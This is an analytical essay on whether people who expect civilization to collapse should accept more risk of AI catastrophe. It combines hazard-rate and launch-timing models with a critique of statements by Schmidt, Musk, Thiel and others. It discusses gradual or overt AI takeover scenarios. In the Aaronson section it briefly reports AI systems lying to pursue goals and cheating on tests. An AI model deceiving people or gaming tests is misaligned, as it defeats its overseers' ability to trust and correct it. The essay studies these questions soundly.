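# How expecting civilization to collapse affects tolerance for AI risk

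## What it means to expect collapse anyway

Some people favour faster development of artificial intelligence (AI) because they think civilization is in grave danger without it. As they see it, the world already runs some risk of catastrophe from nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or another cause. AI might remove that risk, but it might also cause a catastrophe of its own. People who think civilization will probably collapse anyway seem to have much less to lose from developing AI than people who think the world is otherwise safe, for whom only its ordinary benefits can offset its dangers.

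Suppose the chance of catastrophe without the technology is 20%, and the technology would end that danger but has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe itself. Using it would then cut the total risk from 20% to 10%. If the risk without it were only 5%, using it would double the total. This comparison assumes that the technology, if it works, removes the other dangers completely, that the two catastrophes are equally bad, and that waiting would not make the technology safer. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the answer can change.

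In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) objects to the common comparison of AI development with Russian roulette, a game that a healthy player can decline. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks.) He prefers to compare AI development to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation carries a much higher risk on the day, but gives the patient many more years if it succeeds. It seems right that no option is safe, but the analogy starts with a patient who is already dying. Whether civilization is dying too, and how soon it would die, is a separate question that depends on what exactly a person expects to happen.

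### Background risk and AI risk

Background risk is the chance of civilizational catastrophe from causes other than the AI decision under discussion. It can include risk from other AI systems. When a company decides whether to train a stronger model, for example, the risk from a rival company's model is part of the background risk.

An AI catastrophe occurs when advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some writers define it more narrowly. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, counts only an irreversible loss of human control. Such a catastrophe can be gradual, though people usually picture it as sudden. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an overt takeover by an uncontrollable system with a gradual build-up of smaller disruptions that weaken economic and political structures until recovery is impossible.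 People living through the gradual kind might well mistake it for the collapse they had expected all along, and count harm caused by AI as background risk.

AI risk tolerance is the highest probability of AI catastrophe that an actor would accept in order to go ahead. Actors seldom state one, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does so in a proposal that Gan takes as a starting point. The proposal would limit the existential risk that each leading AI company may impose to, for example, 1% a month. The total risk this allows depends on how long the limit applies. A company that ran the full 1% every month would reach about 17% after 18 months and 26% after 30.

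Acceleration, finally, means building or deploying advanced AI sooner than safety considerations alone would suggest. Economists sometimes use the word more broadly. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that acceleration tends to lower long-run danger, but they mean faster progress in all technologies together, including both vaccines and the means to engineer pathogens. They point out that this basic result does not cover speeding up only some technologies, so it does not by itself support building AI faster.

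### How a small yearly danger adds up

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Even a low rate adds up. If the hazard is 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or about 10%.

If the chance of collapse is 1% each year, the chance of collapse within a century is 63%. Someone who says collapse is likely within a lifetime must be assuming an annual risk of roughly 1%, or one that rises steeply over time.

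Natural dangers are too small to explain an expectation that civilization will soon collapse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural hazard of human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year, or roughly one in 8,700 a century, based on the record of large natural catastrophes and the typical survival of other mammal species. In an interview with Andy Fitch about *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord says the risks humanity poses to itself first exceeded the natural ones with the atomic bomb. So anyone who expects civilization to end soon is, knowingly or not, making a claim about human conduct, which people can change more easily than the path of an asteroid.

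Expecting collapse "anyway" can mean different things, depending on whether the danger is thought to be temporary. If the hazard rate never falls below some fixed level above zero, however low, a catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that humanity can escape this only if the hazards of all future years add up to a finite sum, which requires the rate to fall towards zero. Two people can therefore agree that civilization is in great danger and still disagree about what to do. A cautious wait may look survivable to someone who thinks humanity is passing through a dangerous period and will be much safer if it gets through. Someone who thinks the danger will persist unless something drastic changes will expect waiting only to delay the catastrophe.

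A state risk comes from being in a situation and accumulates for as long as the situation lasts. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from moving from one situation to another, and people face it only once. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on a site about how to do the most good, traces the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Its example of a state risk is an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody builds a defence. Its clearest example of a transition risk is AI, because the danger begins with the move to the new state and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes.

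The heart patient is choosing between a state risk (the disease) and a transition risk (the operation). Waiting adds to the risk from the disease, and it reduces the risk from the operation only if someone uses the time to improve the procedure.

In Gan's model, AI carries both kinds of danger. Training a stronger system, whose properties nobody yet knows, brings a step hazard for each gain in capability. Using a system of a given capability brings a state hazard for every month it stays in use. A slower pace leaves the step hazard unchanged but adds months of state hazard, and even a complete pause does not stop the state hazard from systems already in use. Something similar holds for technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of their paper, criticize earlier studies for assuming that a world which stops developing is perfectly safe, which is false if any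 risky technology already exists. Safety research can still lower both of Gan's hazards, so this is not a case for speed, but a fair comparison has to include the danger added by waiting.

### Four beliefs that people call doom

Surveys suggest that people use "the end of the world" loosely. In a study of 1,409 religiously diverse Americans described by UC Irvine, about a third agreed that the world would end within their lifetime. But in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the median estimate of the chance that humanity dies out this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. The samples differ, and few people are practised at giving probabilities, but the wording probably matters more. "The end of the world" can mean a religious event with something after it, and the first study measured beliefs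 about what comes after, whereas extinction would leave nobody to see it.

People call at least four different expectations "doom", and an argument about AI that is sound for one can fail for another.

Human extinction is the simplest meaning of "collapse." If a person fears extinction from other causes, the danger from AI is of the same kind, and a direct comparison of 20% with 10% is most defensible.

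In a collapse, cities empty, states fail and most people may die, but the survivors' descendants may rebuild after some centuries. Ord also describes a case in which a catastrophe ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever. For most purposes that case belongs with extinction, since it too permanently limits what humanity can become. People disagree about how much worse extinction is than a collapse that allows recovery. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) asked British participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Of those who ranked the outcomes in that order from best to worst, only 23% thought that the step from 80% to 100% was the greater loss. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised an earlier version of the comparison, thought that this step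 was much the greater loss because only extinction prevents all future generations from existing. When another group was told that survivors would go on to a very long and far better future, 77% agreed that the last step was the greater loss.

Someone who expects collapse will tolerate much less AI risk if they think extinction is far worse than a collapse with recovery. Suppose they see a 50% chance of a collapse that kills 80% of people, and believe AI would certainly prevent it if it did not kill everybody first. If they count deaths among people now alive, the expected toll of the collapse is 40% of them, so they could accept up to a 40% chance of extinction from AI. If they instead consider extinction a hundred times as bad as a collapse with recovery, the same forecast of collapse would let them accept at most a 0.5% chance.

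People also use "collapse" to mean national or economic decline, such as a country losing its place to a rival, or decades of stagnation, debt and political decay. These are serious harms, but nearly everyone survives them, and later generations can repair much of the damage. They matter far less, compared with a danger to the whole species, than people's tone suggests. Decline can still add to background risk indirectly, by making real catastrophes more likely. Ord calls such conditions risk factors, and guesses that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the coming century's existential risk. He also gives mass unemployment as an example, and AI might cause it, so hurrying AI to escape decline could add to the same kind of danger.

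The last expectation is of one's own death, which is almost certain. Bostrom responds to the slogan that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, by noting that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die each day, and medicine from a superintelligence might save many of those now alive. Bostrom's simplest model compares only the years of life that existing people can expect. In that model, building superintelligence at once is worthwhile if the risk of it killing everyone is below 97%. This threshold does not depend on expecting civilization to collapse, which is different from expecting to die. Civilization has continued despite individual deaths because others were born.

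Bostrom reaches the figure by adopting a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist regardless of the choice. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on the choice, and Bostrom leaves that analysis for other work. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group's guide to his earlier book, explains that Bostrom by contrast considered fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable there, largely because the state risks of the world before AI seemed low compared with the step risk of AI itself. The guide also notes that the person-affecting view favours speed. The 97% is based on the interests of individuals, so reading it as a tolerance for risking civilization confuses two kinds of doom.

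### Whether people should accept more risk, and whether they do

Even when the expected collapse is clearly defined, two questions remain that writers on the subject easily confuse. The normative question is whether a person who expects collapse has good reason to accept a larger chance of AI catastrophe. The predictive question is whether people who expect collapse do in fact accept a larger chance. Answering yes to one does not settle the other, because a sound argument may persuade nobody, and people may take great risks out of despair, ambition or a mistake about the odds. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since someone who already wants to build AI has a motive to believe that the world cannot do without it.

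Coleman and colleagues use expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, as a standard for what a rational person would do, not as a description of how people decide. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they asked how likely human extinction would have to be this century to deserve the highest priority. Half the participants first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, so many more people were committed, by their own figures, to putting extinction first. Yet when they had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and things like healthcare and education, their preferences did not measurably change. The experiment was about priorities, not AI, so it cannot settle how people who expect collapse would treat an AI gamble. But it is a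 good reason not to infer what people will do from what their stated probabilities imply.

Some argue that a higher background risk justifies accepting more risk from AI, because holding back is dangerous too. Others argue that it calls for more care with AI. There are also two explanations for why expecting collapse might lead people to take more risk in practice, whether or not they should. One explanation is that leaders who are already set to lose will take bad bets because other people bear most of any further loss, which economists call gambling for resurrection. The other is that people who see only losses ahead, compared with a reference point such as the safe world they feel entitled to, misjudge the gamble and take risks they would refuse if they saw the same outcomes as gains.

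## What advocates of the argument say

Several well-known supporters of AI have argued publicly that people should accept its dangers because the world is in such trouble without it. Most did so while answering a question about something else. A complete version of the argument needs three premises: that the world is heading for ruin if nothing changes, that AI can prevent it, and that AI's own danger is smaller than the danger it would remove. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery includes all three, but most public statements leave out at least one.

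### Missed climate goals

On 1 October 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, spoke at a summit on AI and energy in Washington. Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI* reports that he funds the think tank that held it. According to Windows Central's *Former Google CEO says AI firms should build data centers*, Schmidt was asked whether AI could advance without harming the environment. He said "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway", and blamed a lack of organization. He granted that AI's demand for electricity would be a problem, but said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it and having the problem".

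Some quotations of Schmidt's remark omit its closing words, "and having the problem". Those words express his claim that restraint would not save the climate, so giving up AI would gain nothing. But a world that misses its climate goals can miss them by a little or by a lot, and extra emissions do harm in either case. Schmidt also didn't say how bad missing the goals would be, or how AI would fix the problem.

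He called AI "the arrival of an alien intelligence" and acknowledged that "we may make mistakes" in using it, but the downside he weighed was its electricity use and the resulting emissions. He left out the danger of an AI catastrophe, so readers cannot tell what chance of human extinction he would accept.

The scientist and author Gary Marcus replied to him in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, noting that Schmidt has a large stake in companies that build AI. Marcus thought the promised benefits were speculative and the environmental harm much better supported, since Microsoft wanted the entire output of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and coal plants due to close might stay open. He also said Schmidt had failed to distinguish between kinds of AI. Generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, was using most of the power, while smaller specialized systems seemed more likely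 to help the climate. Marcus argued that society "has to have a vote" on such a bet, and objected to a few billionaires placing it for everyone.

Part of this reply is out of date. Marcus doubted that generative AI could help with the climate when it could not reason reliably about river-crossing puzzles, and the models have improved enormously since. The objection about who decides does not depend on what the models can do. One of Marcus's readers raised another point that does not depend on it either, commenting that the climate is getting worse because people won't act, not because they don't know what to do. Schmidt's own explanation, that "we're not organized", suggests much the same. If the obstacle is political, even a brilliant AI will remove it only by making clean energy so cheap that hardly anyone has to be persuaded. That could happen, but Schmidt would have to argue for it.

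### National bankruptcy

Elon Musk described the future without AI in much stronger terms. In the February 2026 podcast episode *Elon Musk*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he had bothered to cut US government spending if he expected AI and robots to make the economy grow so fast. Musk answered that without them "we're actually totally screwed", because interest payments on the national debt already exceeded the military budget. He said the United States was "1000% going to go bankrupt as a country" without AI and robots, and that "nothing else will solve the national debt". He had hoped the cuts would delay bankruptcy until the technology was ready.

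Musk explicitly predicted both the bankruptcy and the rescue by AI, and expressed no doubt about either. His answer left out the danger of AI itself, which he had discussed earlier in the same interview. There he said he was not sure that AI was the main risk he worried about. He didn't think humans would stay in control of something vastly more intelligent, and he hoped that an AI built to understand the universe would find humanity too interesting to destroy. "These things are only probabilities, they're not certainties", he added, but he didn't estimate them. He never weighed this danger against the debt. Combining the two passages gives an argument for risking human extinction to save one country from bankruptcy, which is a poor trade because the people of a bankrupt country can still recover.

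Musk also described a similar rule for running his companies. He takes drastic action only when he concludes that without it "we have no chance of success". This rule is sensible for a failing engineering project, where little more than the project itself can be lost, but much worse when the drastic action could destroy things that the failure would have spared.

Even the bankruptcy is less certain than Musk made it sound. Fortune's report on the interview noted that the government can borrow cheaply because the dollar is the world's reserve currency, and that a country is less likely to default outright if it borrows in its own currency and its central bank can buy its bonds. The report also cited a warning from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget that "some form of crisis is almost inevitable" without a change of course. The problem is real, then, but a change of course could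 include ordinary taxes and spending cuts. Musk, who like Schmidt is pessimistic about the politics, dismissed that route because he had found even obvious waste extremely hard to cut.

In a study for the Brookings Institution, the economists Ben Harris, Neil Mehrotra and William Overcash examined whether AI could do what Musk expects. *Elon Musk says AI is the only way to fix*, by the journalist Eleanor Pringle (2026), reported their results that July, when the debt stood at $39.5 trillion. The economists first considered a simple case, in which AI raises productivity as a traditional improvement in technology would. In that case, the annual deficit falls by over $2 trillion, or almost five percentage points of GDP, and the government runs a surplus before interest payments.

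They then considered what else AI might do to the budget:

- Better health care lets people live longer and draw more in social security.
- People who lose their jobs need income support.
- Governments spend more on defence to compete in AI.
- Income moves from wages, which the government taxes heavily, to profits and capital, which it taxes less.
- Demand for investment pushes up interest rates, and with them the cost of the debt.

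Together these effects cancel between half and two-thirds of the improvement, which would leave roughly $0.7 trillion to $1 trillion a year of the $2 trillion. The economists concluded that AI growth was unlikely to close the gap fully, even in more optimistic scenarios.

Musk could reply that the study's growth estimates are too low, since he foresees double-digit rates within a few years. But several of the offsets come from the same upheaval that would produce such growth, so they would probably increase with it. Musk has also predicted, as Fortune noted, that AI and robots will cause significant deflation, which would make existing debts harder to repay. If only AI could solve the debt, and even AI can't, then bankruptcy will come anyway and the debt is hardly a reason to take risks with AI. The study more plausibly implies that AI would help and Congress would have to do the rest.

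### Stagnation and a shrinking population

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, fears stagnation. He has argued since 2011 that technological progress slowed around 1970 in almost every field except computing. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, quoted at length in New Savanna's *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025), he said that if society does not find "a way back to the future", then "it unravels, it doesn't work." He defines the middle class as people who expect their children to do better than themselves, so by his definition a society without growth eventually has no middle class. In The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel* (2026), he added that budget deficits and student debt both presuppose a lot of future growth.

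Thiel has come closer than Schmidt or Musk to saying that AI's danger is the smaller one. In the Hoover Institution's October 2024 interview *Apocalypse Now*, he said that new technologies are dangerous, but that "it's even more dangerous not to do them". Without growth, he argued, people can get ahead only at one another's expense, and politics becomes nastier and more totalitarian. He was speaking of technology in general and gave no odds. He also said people should worry less about Armageddon than about a world government that promises safety, which he identifies with the Antichrist of Christian prophecy, "because no one's worried about it". Neglect is a good reason to give a danger more attention, but it doesn't show that the danger is likelier or worse than the one people already fear.

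Thiel's case is weakest on whether AI can rescue civilization. He told Douthat that AI was "more than a nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society, and compared it to the internet, which he thinks added perhaps 1% a year to growth for 10 or 15 years. "I'm not sure it's enough to really end the stagnation", he said. He would still go ahead with AI because he sees no other source of progress, and he accepted that it has dangers.

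Thiel's modest estimate of AI makes its danger easier to tolerate, since a technology on the scale of the internet is unlikely to kill everyone. But such a technology is also unlikely to save civilization. Someone who thinks AI is powerful enough to reverse fifty years of stagnation should also think it powerful enough to do great harm, and so can't rely on Thiel's reason for being calm about it.

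The journalist Jeet Heer (2025), in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*, accepts that growth slowed in the 1970s but rejects Thiel's view that the 1960s counterculture was to blame. He points out that decades of deregulation and lower taxes, which Thiel favours, have not ended the slowdown. If Heer is right that its causes are economic, AI may not be the only remedy left to try. Heer also emphasises that Thiel hesitated at length before saying yes when Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. They had just discussed whether people might merge with machines or give way to a successor species, so Thiel may have been hesitating over what counts as human. His hesitation is therefore poor evidence that he would accept a high chance of everyone dying.

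The economist Robin Hanson has a similar fear, but gives a more specific reason for it. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that the number of innovations people find each year depends on the size of the world economy. If the economy shrinks to X% of its peak, people will find at most X% as many innovations a year as at the peak. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, on the same blog, he predicts that falling fertility will make the world's population peak in about thirty years. Innovation would then "grind to a halt", plausibly for many centuries, unless cheap human-level AI arrives before the decline goes too far.

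The Stanford economist Chad Jones has modelled the same danger. SIEPR's *A shrinking global population could slow technological progress* describes two outcomes in his model: an "expanding cosmos", in which knowledge, population and incomes all keep rising, and an "empty planet", in which a falling population produces fewer ideas.

A small calculation shows what such a halt would involve. Suppose that after the peak the rate of innovation halves every 60 years. All the innovation in the endless future then adds up to

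60 / ln 2 ≈ 87 years

of innovation at the peak rate. This is a real limit, but not obviously a ruinous one. If productivity was growing by 2% a year at the peak, 87 years' worth of growth would still make people more than five times as productive. One commenter on Overcoming Bias objected along these lines that innovation would slow but never stop, so each generation would be better off than the last. Another offered the Renaissance as a counterexample, since it followed a plague that had killed half of Europe, though he conceded that it was not mainly a burst of new technology.

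Hanson's rescue is the easiest of these to understand, because AI would do the work of the inventors who were never born. But his argument is only about innovation, and it supports a gamble only if one also judges AI safe enough. The danger he describes is also distant. If the population peaks in thirty years and its decline takes decades more to do serious harm, spending another ten years on safety would add little harm from the decline. His forecast is therefore a reason to build AI eventually, but a weak reason to build it faster.

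### An estimate of the odds

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote that even before AI he had thought the chance of an existential catastrophe this century was "way higher than 2%", because of nuclear war, climate change or ecological collapse. He gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar chance, "maybe even a higher one", that it would play a central part in saving humanity. On balance he favoured going ahead with AI research, "with extreme caution, but proceeding".

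Aaronson's argument contains all three premises, but the high background risk matters less than it seems to. If that risk is 20%, then on his figures AI removes about two percentage points of danger and adds about two, so the total stays at 20%. If it were 50%, the total would stay at 50%. The argument depends on how much of the danger AI would remove, and a higher background risk only means there is more to remove.

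Aaronson had also stated his "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said it might be as high as 0.02, which some readers mistook for his estimate of the danger. He was the only one of the advocates to state an explicit tolerance for AI risk, but he would accept that risk to gain knowledge, not to avoid collapse.

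Most of his post was about things other than background risk. He disliked being asked to fear a mind because it was smarter than his, which reminded him of the bullies at his school. He also doubted the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, because he thought learning tends to improve people's goals as well as their abilities.

Two years later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson discussed a draft of the book of the same name by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. He was now convinced that governments "need to shift to a more cautious approach to AI" and that citizens should press them to, and he wished he had reached this position sooner. He had changed his mind because AI systems had lied to people in pursuit of a goal and cheated on tests, and because companies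 had dropped their safety commitments as they raced one another. In 2023 he had endorsed a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about planning for powerful AI, and had hoped that society would hold the company to it.

The change was partial. Aaronson had already asked for extreme caution in 2023, and in 2025 he was still much less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares. He still doubted the orthogonality thesis, and suspected that practical obstacles would slow any AI that tried to take over the world. He gave no new probability, so it is unknown how far his estimate had moved.

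Aaronson does not seem to have become more hopeful about the world's other problems, either. When a reader commented that most people would now prefer a quick death by AI to a slow one through human malice or inaction, he replied that demoralized people are liable to say "let the asteroid come", so even apparently unrelated risks to civilization can be closely related. He wanted to deal with them "crisis by crisis", and named climate change, authoritarianism and nuclear war alongside uncontrolled AI. At least in his case, a bleak view of the world went with both support for AI research in 2023 and a call for more restraint in 2025. His view of AI and the companies building it had changed in between.

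### Whether the pessimism or the stake comes first

Most of these people had something to gain from AI. Musk runs companies that build AI and robots, Thiel was an early investor in OpenAI, and Marcus raised Schmidt's investments as a conflict of interest. They may have despaired of the world and backed AI as the best hope. Or they may have already committed themselves to AI and found a gloomy forecast useful, perhaps without noticing, which could be called motivated pessimism. Fortune (2026) suggests something similar in an article on an essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe. The essay's Antichrist is a kindly technocrat who appeals to existential risk to justify sweeping powers, and the article says he looks exactly like "the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel".

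The timing suggests that Thiel and Musk probably didn't invent their gloom to sell AI. Thiel published his stagnation thesis in 2011, long before the current AI boom, and Musk had worried about the national debt for long enough to spend months trying to cut government spending. But Thiel was already a technology investor in 2011, and people can draw convenient new conclusions from old worries. Schmidt's case is less clear. Thiel recalls debating him in 2012, when Schmidt's position was roughly that "everything's going great", and says Schmidt has since come round to some extent. Schmidt may have changed his mind because of events or because of his investments, and the debate was about technological progress, not the climate.

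Their pessimism is also conditional. Musk, who says the United States will fail without AI, ended the same interview by recommending optimism because it makes people happier even when they are wrong. Schmidt and Thiel, too, are pessimistic mainly about a future in which people hold AI back. Someone selling AI would want others to believe this, but someone who had sincerely concluded that AI is the only remedy would say the same thing.

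Expecting collapse and tolerating AI risk may have a common cause, rather than one leading to the other. Schmidt thinks people are not organized to meet their climate goals, Musk thinks the government cannot stop even obvious waste, and Thiel thinks institutions have decayed and become afraid of risk. Someone who distrusts governments this much will expect existing problems to get worse and regulation of AI to do more harm than good.

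Sincere and motivated pessimists would say the same things, so we cannot tell from quotations which of these explanations is right. It would help to know what people predicted before they had any stake in AI, whether their forecasts changed when they acquired or sold one, and whether equally pessimistic people with no stake are just as willing to take the risk. A motive would be a reason to check the forecast of ruin against evidence from people who gain nothing by it, as the Brookings economists did with the debt, but it would not make the argument wrong.

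## The case that higher background risk justifies more AI risk

The simplest version of the argument is sound. Suppose humanity can launch a powerful AI today or never, and a successful launch would remove every other danger. Let b be the background risk and p the risk of AI catastrophe. Humanity survives with probability 1 − p if it launches and 1 − b if it doesn't, so launching improves the odds whenever p is smaller than b. The highest acceptable p is lower if AI would remove only some of the danger. Someone who thinks extinction is 95% likely without the AI should accept even a 90% chance that it kills everyone, because launching it doubles the chance of survival from 5% to 10%.

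Because the choice is permanent, b must include the risk from all future years. If the hazard rate never falls below some positive level, however low, b is 100%, and under the rule any AI with the slightest chance of success is worth launching. The rule is this permissive because it is based on the assumption that humanity has only one chance to launch. Developers who wait a year can usually still launch, and by then they may know more about how to make the system safe.

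### When humanity can wait

Damon Binder published a small model of this choice in 2021. Bostrom summarizes it as a tradeoff between state risk and the transition risk of superintelligence.

Let S(t) be the chance that civilization reaches time t without a catastrophe from some other cause, and a(t) the chance that an AI launched at time t goes well. A good outcome requires both, so the best launch date maximizes S(t) × a(t).

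Now suppose humanity waits slightly longer. The background hazard h reduces S by a fraction h per year. Safety research increases a by a fraction a′/a per year, where a′ is the yearly increase in a. The product therefore grows at the rate

a′/a − h.

Humanity should wait while this is positive, and launch once the proportional gain in safety has fallen to the level of the hazard.

To turn this into a figure for AI risk tolerance, assume that AI risk r starts at r₀ and falls exponentially at a rate k, so that r = r₀e^(−kt). Since a = 1 − r, a increases by kr per year, and waiting is worthwhile while kr/(1 − r) is greater than h. The two are equal when

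r = h/(h + k).

This is the largest risk of AI catastrophe that humanity should accept. If the risk is already lower, humanity should launch the AI at once. Otherwise, it should wait (1/k) × ln(r₀(h + k)/h) years for the risk to fall to this level.

The table gives results for a starting AI risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year. The last two columns show the chance of a good outcome.

| Background hazard per year | Chance of catastrophe within a century, without AI | Largest acceptable AI risk | Best wait | Good outcome if launched now | Good outcome at the best date |
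|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 30 years | 80% | 96% |
| 1% | 63% | 9% | 8 years | 80% | 84% |
| 5% | 99% | 33% | none | 80% | 80% |

In all three cases, civilization is certain to end eventually without AI, so the now-or-never rule would justify nearly any gamble. Once humanity can wait, the acceptable risk ranges from 1% to 33%, so believing that civilization will eventually end is not enough to justify a large gamble.

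Even believing that civilization will collapse fairly soon may not justify launching AI now. With these figures, an immediate launch is best only if the hazard is above 2.5% a year, which means a 92% chance of catastrophe within a century. Someone who puts the chance of collapse this century at 63% should still wait about eight years.

### Yearly danger and yearly progress

The rule is easier to interpret in terms of odds, meaning the chance that an AI catastrophe happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The largest acceptable odds are h/k. A person who doubles their estimate of the hazard, or halves their estimate of how fast AI is becoming safer, should accept double the odds. Two people can therefore agree on the chance of collapse but disagree about whether to launch, because one expects safety research to progress much faster.

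If waiting makes AI no safer, even a small background risk favours launching now. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and an AI risk that falls at 0.01% a year, the acceptable AI risk is 91%. An argument for haste therefore needs both a forecast of collapse and a claim about how little delay would improve safety. Schmidt, Musk and Thiel gave their forecasts without saying how much safer a delay might make AI.

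Bostrom found that very fast and very slow progress in safety research both favour an earlier launch, and Binder's model gives the same result. With a 1% hazard and a starting AI risk of 20%, humanity should launch at once, accepting the full 20% risk, if AI risk falls at 4% a year or less. It should wait about eight years if the rate is 10%, but only three years if the rate is 100%, at which the risk drops by nearly two-thirds each year and is down to 1% at launch. So a person who wants to launch soon may have a high tolerance for risk, or may expect the risk to fall quickly.

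Progress is also unlikely to be steady. Bostrom expects a burst when researchers first have a system capable of general intelligence to study, then diminishing returns. If AI risk fell at 100% a year during the burst and 2% a year afterwards, the acceptable risk at a 1% hazard would rise from 1% to 33% after the burst, even if nobody changed their view of the world's other dangers. The rule is also based only on the next step. If such a burst is a few years away, waiting for it can be right even while research is achieving almost nothing.

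*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers the same trade-off but assumes a different pattern of progress. It guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. It puts the combined state risk from nature, nuclear war, climate change and similar causes at 0.003% a year, based mostly on Ord's estimates. On these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. The paper suggests that humanity could delay for a thousand years without accumulating much state risk.

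It treats a delay as harmful when the hazard exceeds about 1% a year. Binder's rule sets the initial limit at 2%, because a background catastrophe in that first year would eliminate only a 50% chance of success. Both limits are far above 0.003%.

Background risk is closer to AI risk when it includes dangers from other new technologies, such as engineered pandemics. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* puts these at about 8% for the century, similar to Ord's 10% for AI. Spread evenly, that is only about 0.08% a year. But a dangerous technology might arrive all at once, and then having AI first could be safer. Suppose one is coming that carries an 8% risk, which a successful AI would prevent. If AI risk is 50% and falls by a percentage point a year, launching AI before that technology arrives reduces total risk only if it means launching less than about four years sooner. With a longer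 rush, the lost safety research would add more risk than having AI first would remove. The paper raises the same problem and favors slowing the other dangerous technologies so that AI can come first without being rushed.

Binder's model also assumes that only AI can end the background danger. Suppose instead that the hazard starts at 1% a year and halves every 20 years, because people gradually deal with the other dangers themselves. All future hazard then adds up to

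0.01 × 20 / ln 2 ≈ 0.29,

which is a 25% chance of catastrophe over the whole future. Never launching leaves a 75% chance of survival, so humanity should refuse any AI with a risk above 25%, even if safety research has stopped for good. Under a constant hazard it would have had to launch eventually, whatever the risk.

### Dropping the model's other assumptions

**All successes are equally good.** Binder's model counts only whether humanity reaches a good outcome. Suppose that in the now-or-never choice a world with successful AI is worth v times as much as a world that survives without it. The acceptable risk becomes

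1 − (1 − b)/v.

If AI makes the world twice as good, the acceptable AI risk is 50% with no background risk, and a 20% background risk raises it only to 60%. If AI makes the world ten times as good, the same background risk raises the acceptable AI risk from 90% to 92%. The more someone expects to gain from AI, the less expecting collapse increases the AI risk they can accept.

These figures are high because they assume that a world twice as good is worth an even chance of losing everything. Few people feel that way about wealth, since a second fortune adds less to a person's life than the first. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs existential risk against faster growth in consumption under different degrees of risk aversion. It finds that society spends much too little on AI safety, even in a case where extra consumption can keep adding to welfare without limit. Chad Jones models a planner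 deciding how long to run an AI that boosts growth but carries a risk of extinction each year. Bostrom notes that the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

Timing can also affect how good a success is. If each year of preparation would make the eventual outcome 1% better, that cancels the reason a 1% annual hazard gives for launching sooner. Impatience instead raises the acceptable AI risk. Suppose someone cares only about the world after a successful launch and values it 3% less for each year of delay. In the earlier example, with a hazard of 0.1% a year, their acceptable AI risk rises from 1% to 24%. Nearly all of that tolerance comes from impatience, so it would be misleading to present it as a response to the danger of collapse.

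Background danger can also raise tolerance for AI risk even if AI does nothing to reduce that danger. The philosopher David Thorstad found that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower, according to *Summary*, Harris's account of his paper. This is because humanity can expect about five more centuries at a constant risk of 20% a century, but about a hundred at 1%. If AI offered ordinary benefits worth as much as one extra century of life for everyone, humanity could accept roughly a 20% chance of extinction to get them in the more dangerous world, but only 1% in the safer one. By the same calculation, preventing any single catastrophe is less valuable in a dangerous world, unless it also makes later centuries safer.

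The argument assumes that **all failures are final**. If civilization would recover from a collapse, counting that collapse as a complete loss makes the acceptable AI risk too high. An AI project that fails to produce a working system makes little difference, as long as its developers lose little and can try again. An AI accident that people survived and learned from would also count for less than a final catastrophe, which would favour an earlier launch. But most of the AI risk that worries people comes from failures that would allow no second attempt.

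The argument assumes that one decision maker chooses how long the world waits for advanced AI, but no developer can choose this in a race. If one developer holds back while its rivals continue, it improves safety only a little, and the rivals' systems add to the background risk it faces. Both effects make it willing to accept more risk from its own AI. A government that fears for its own survival will likewise base its decision on a higher background risk than humanity as a whole should use.

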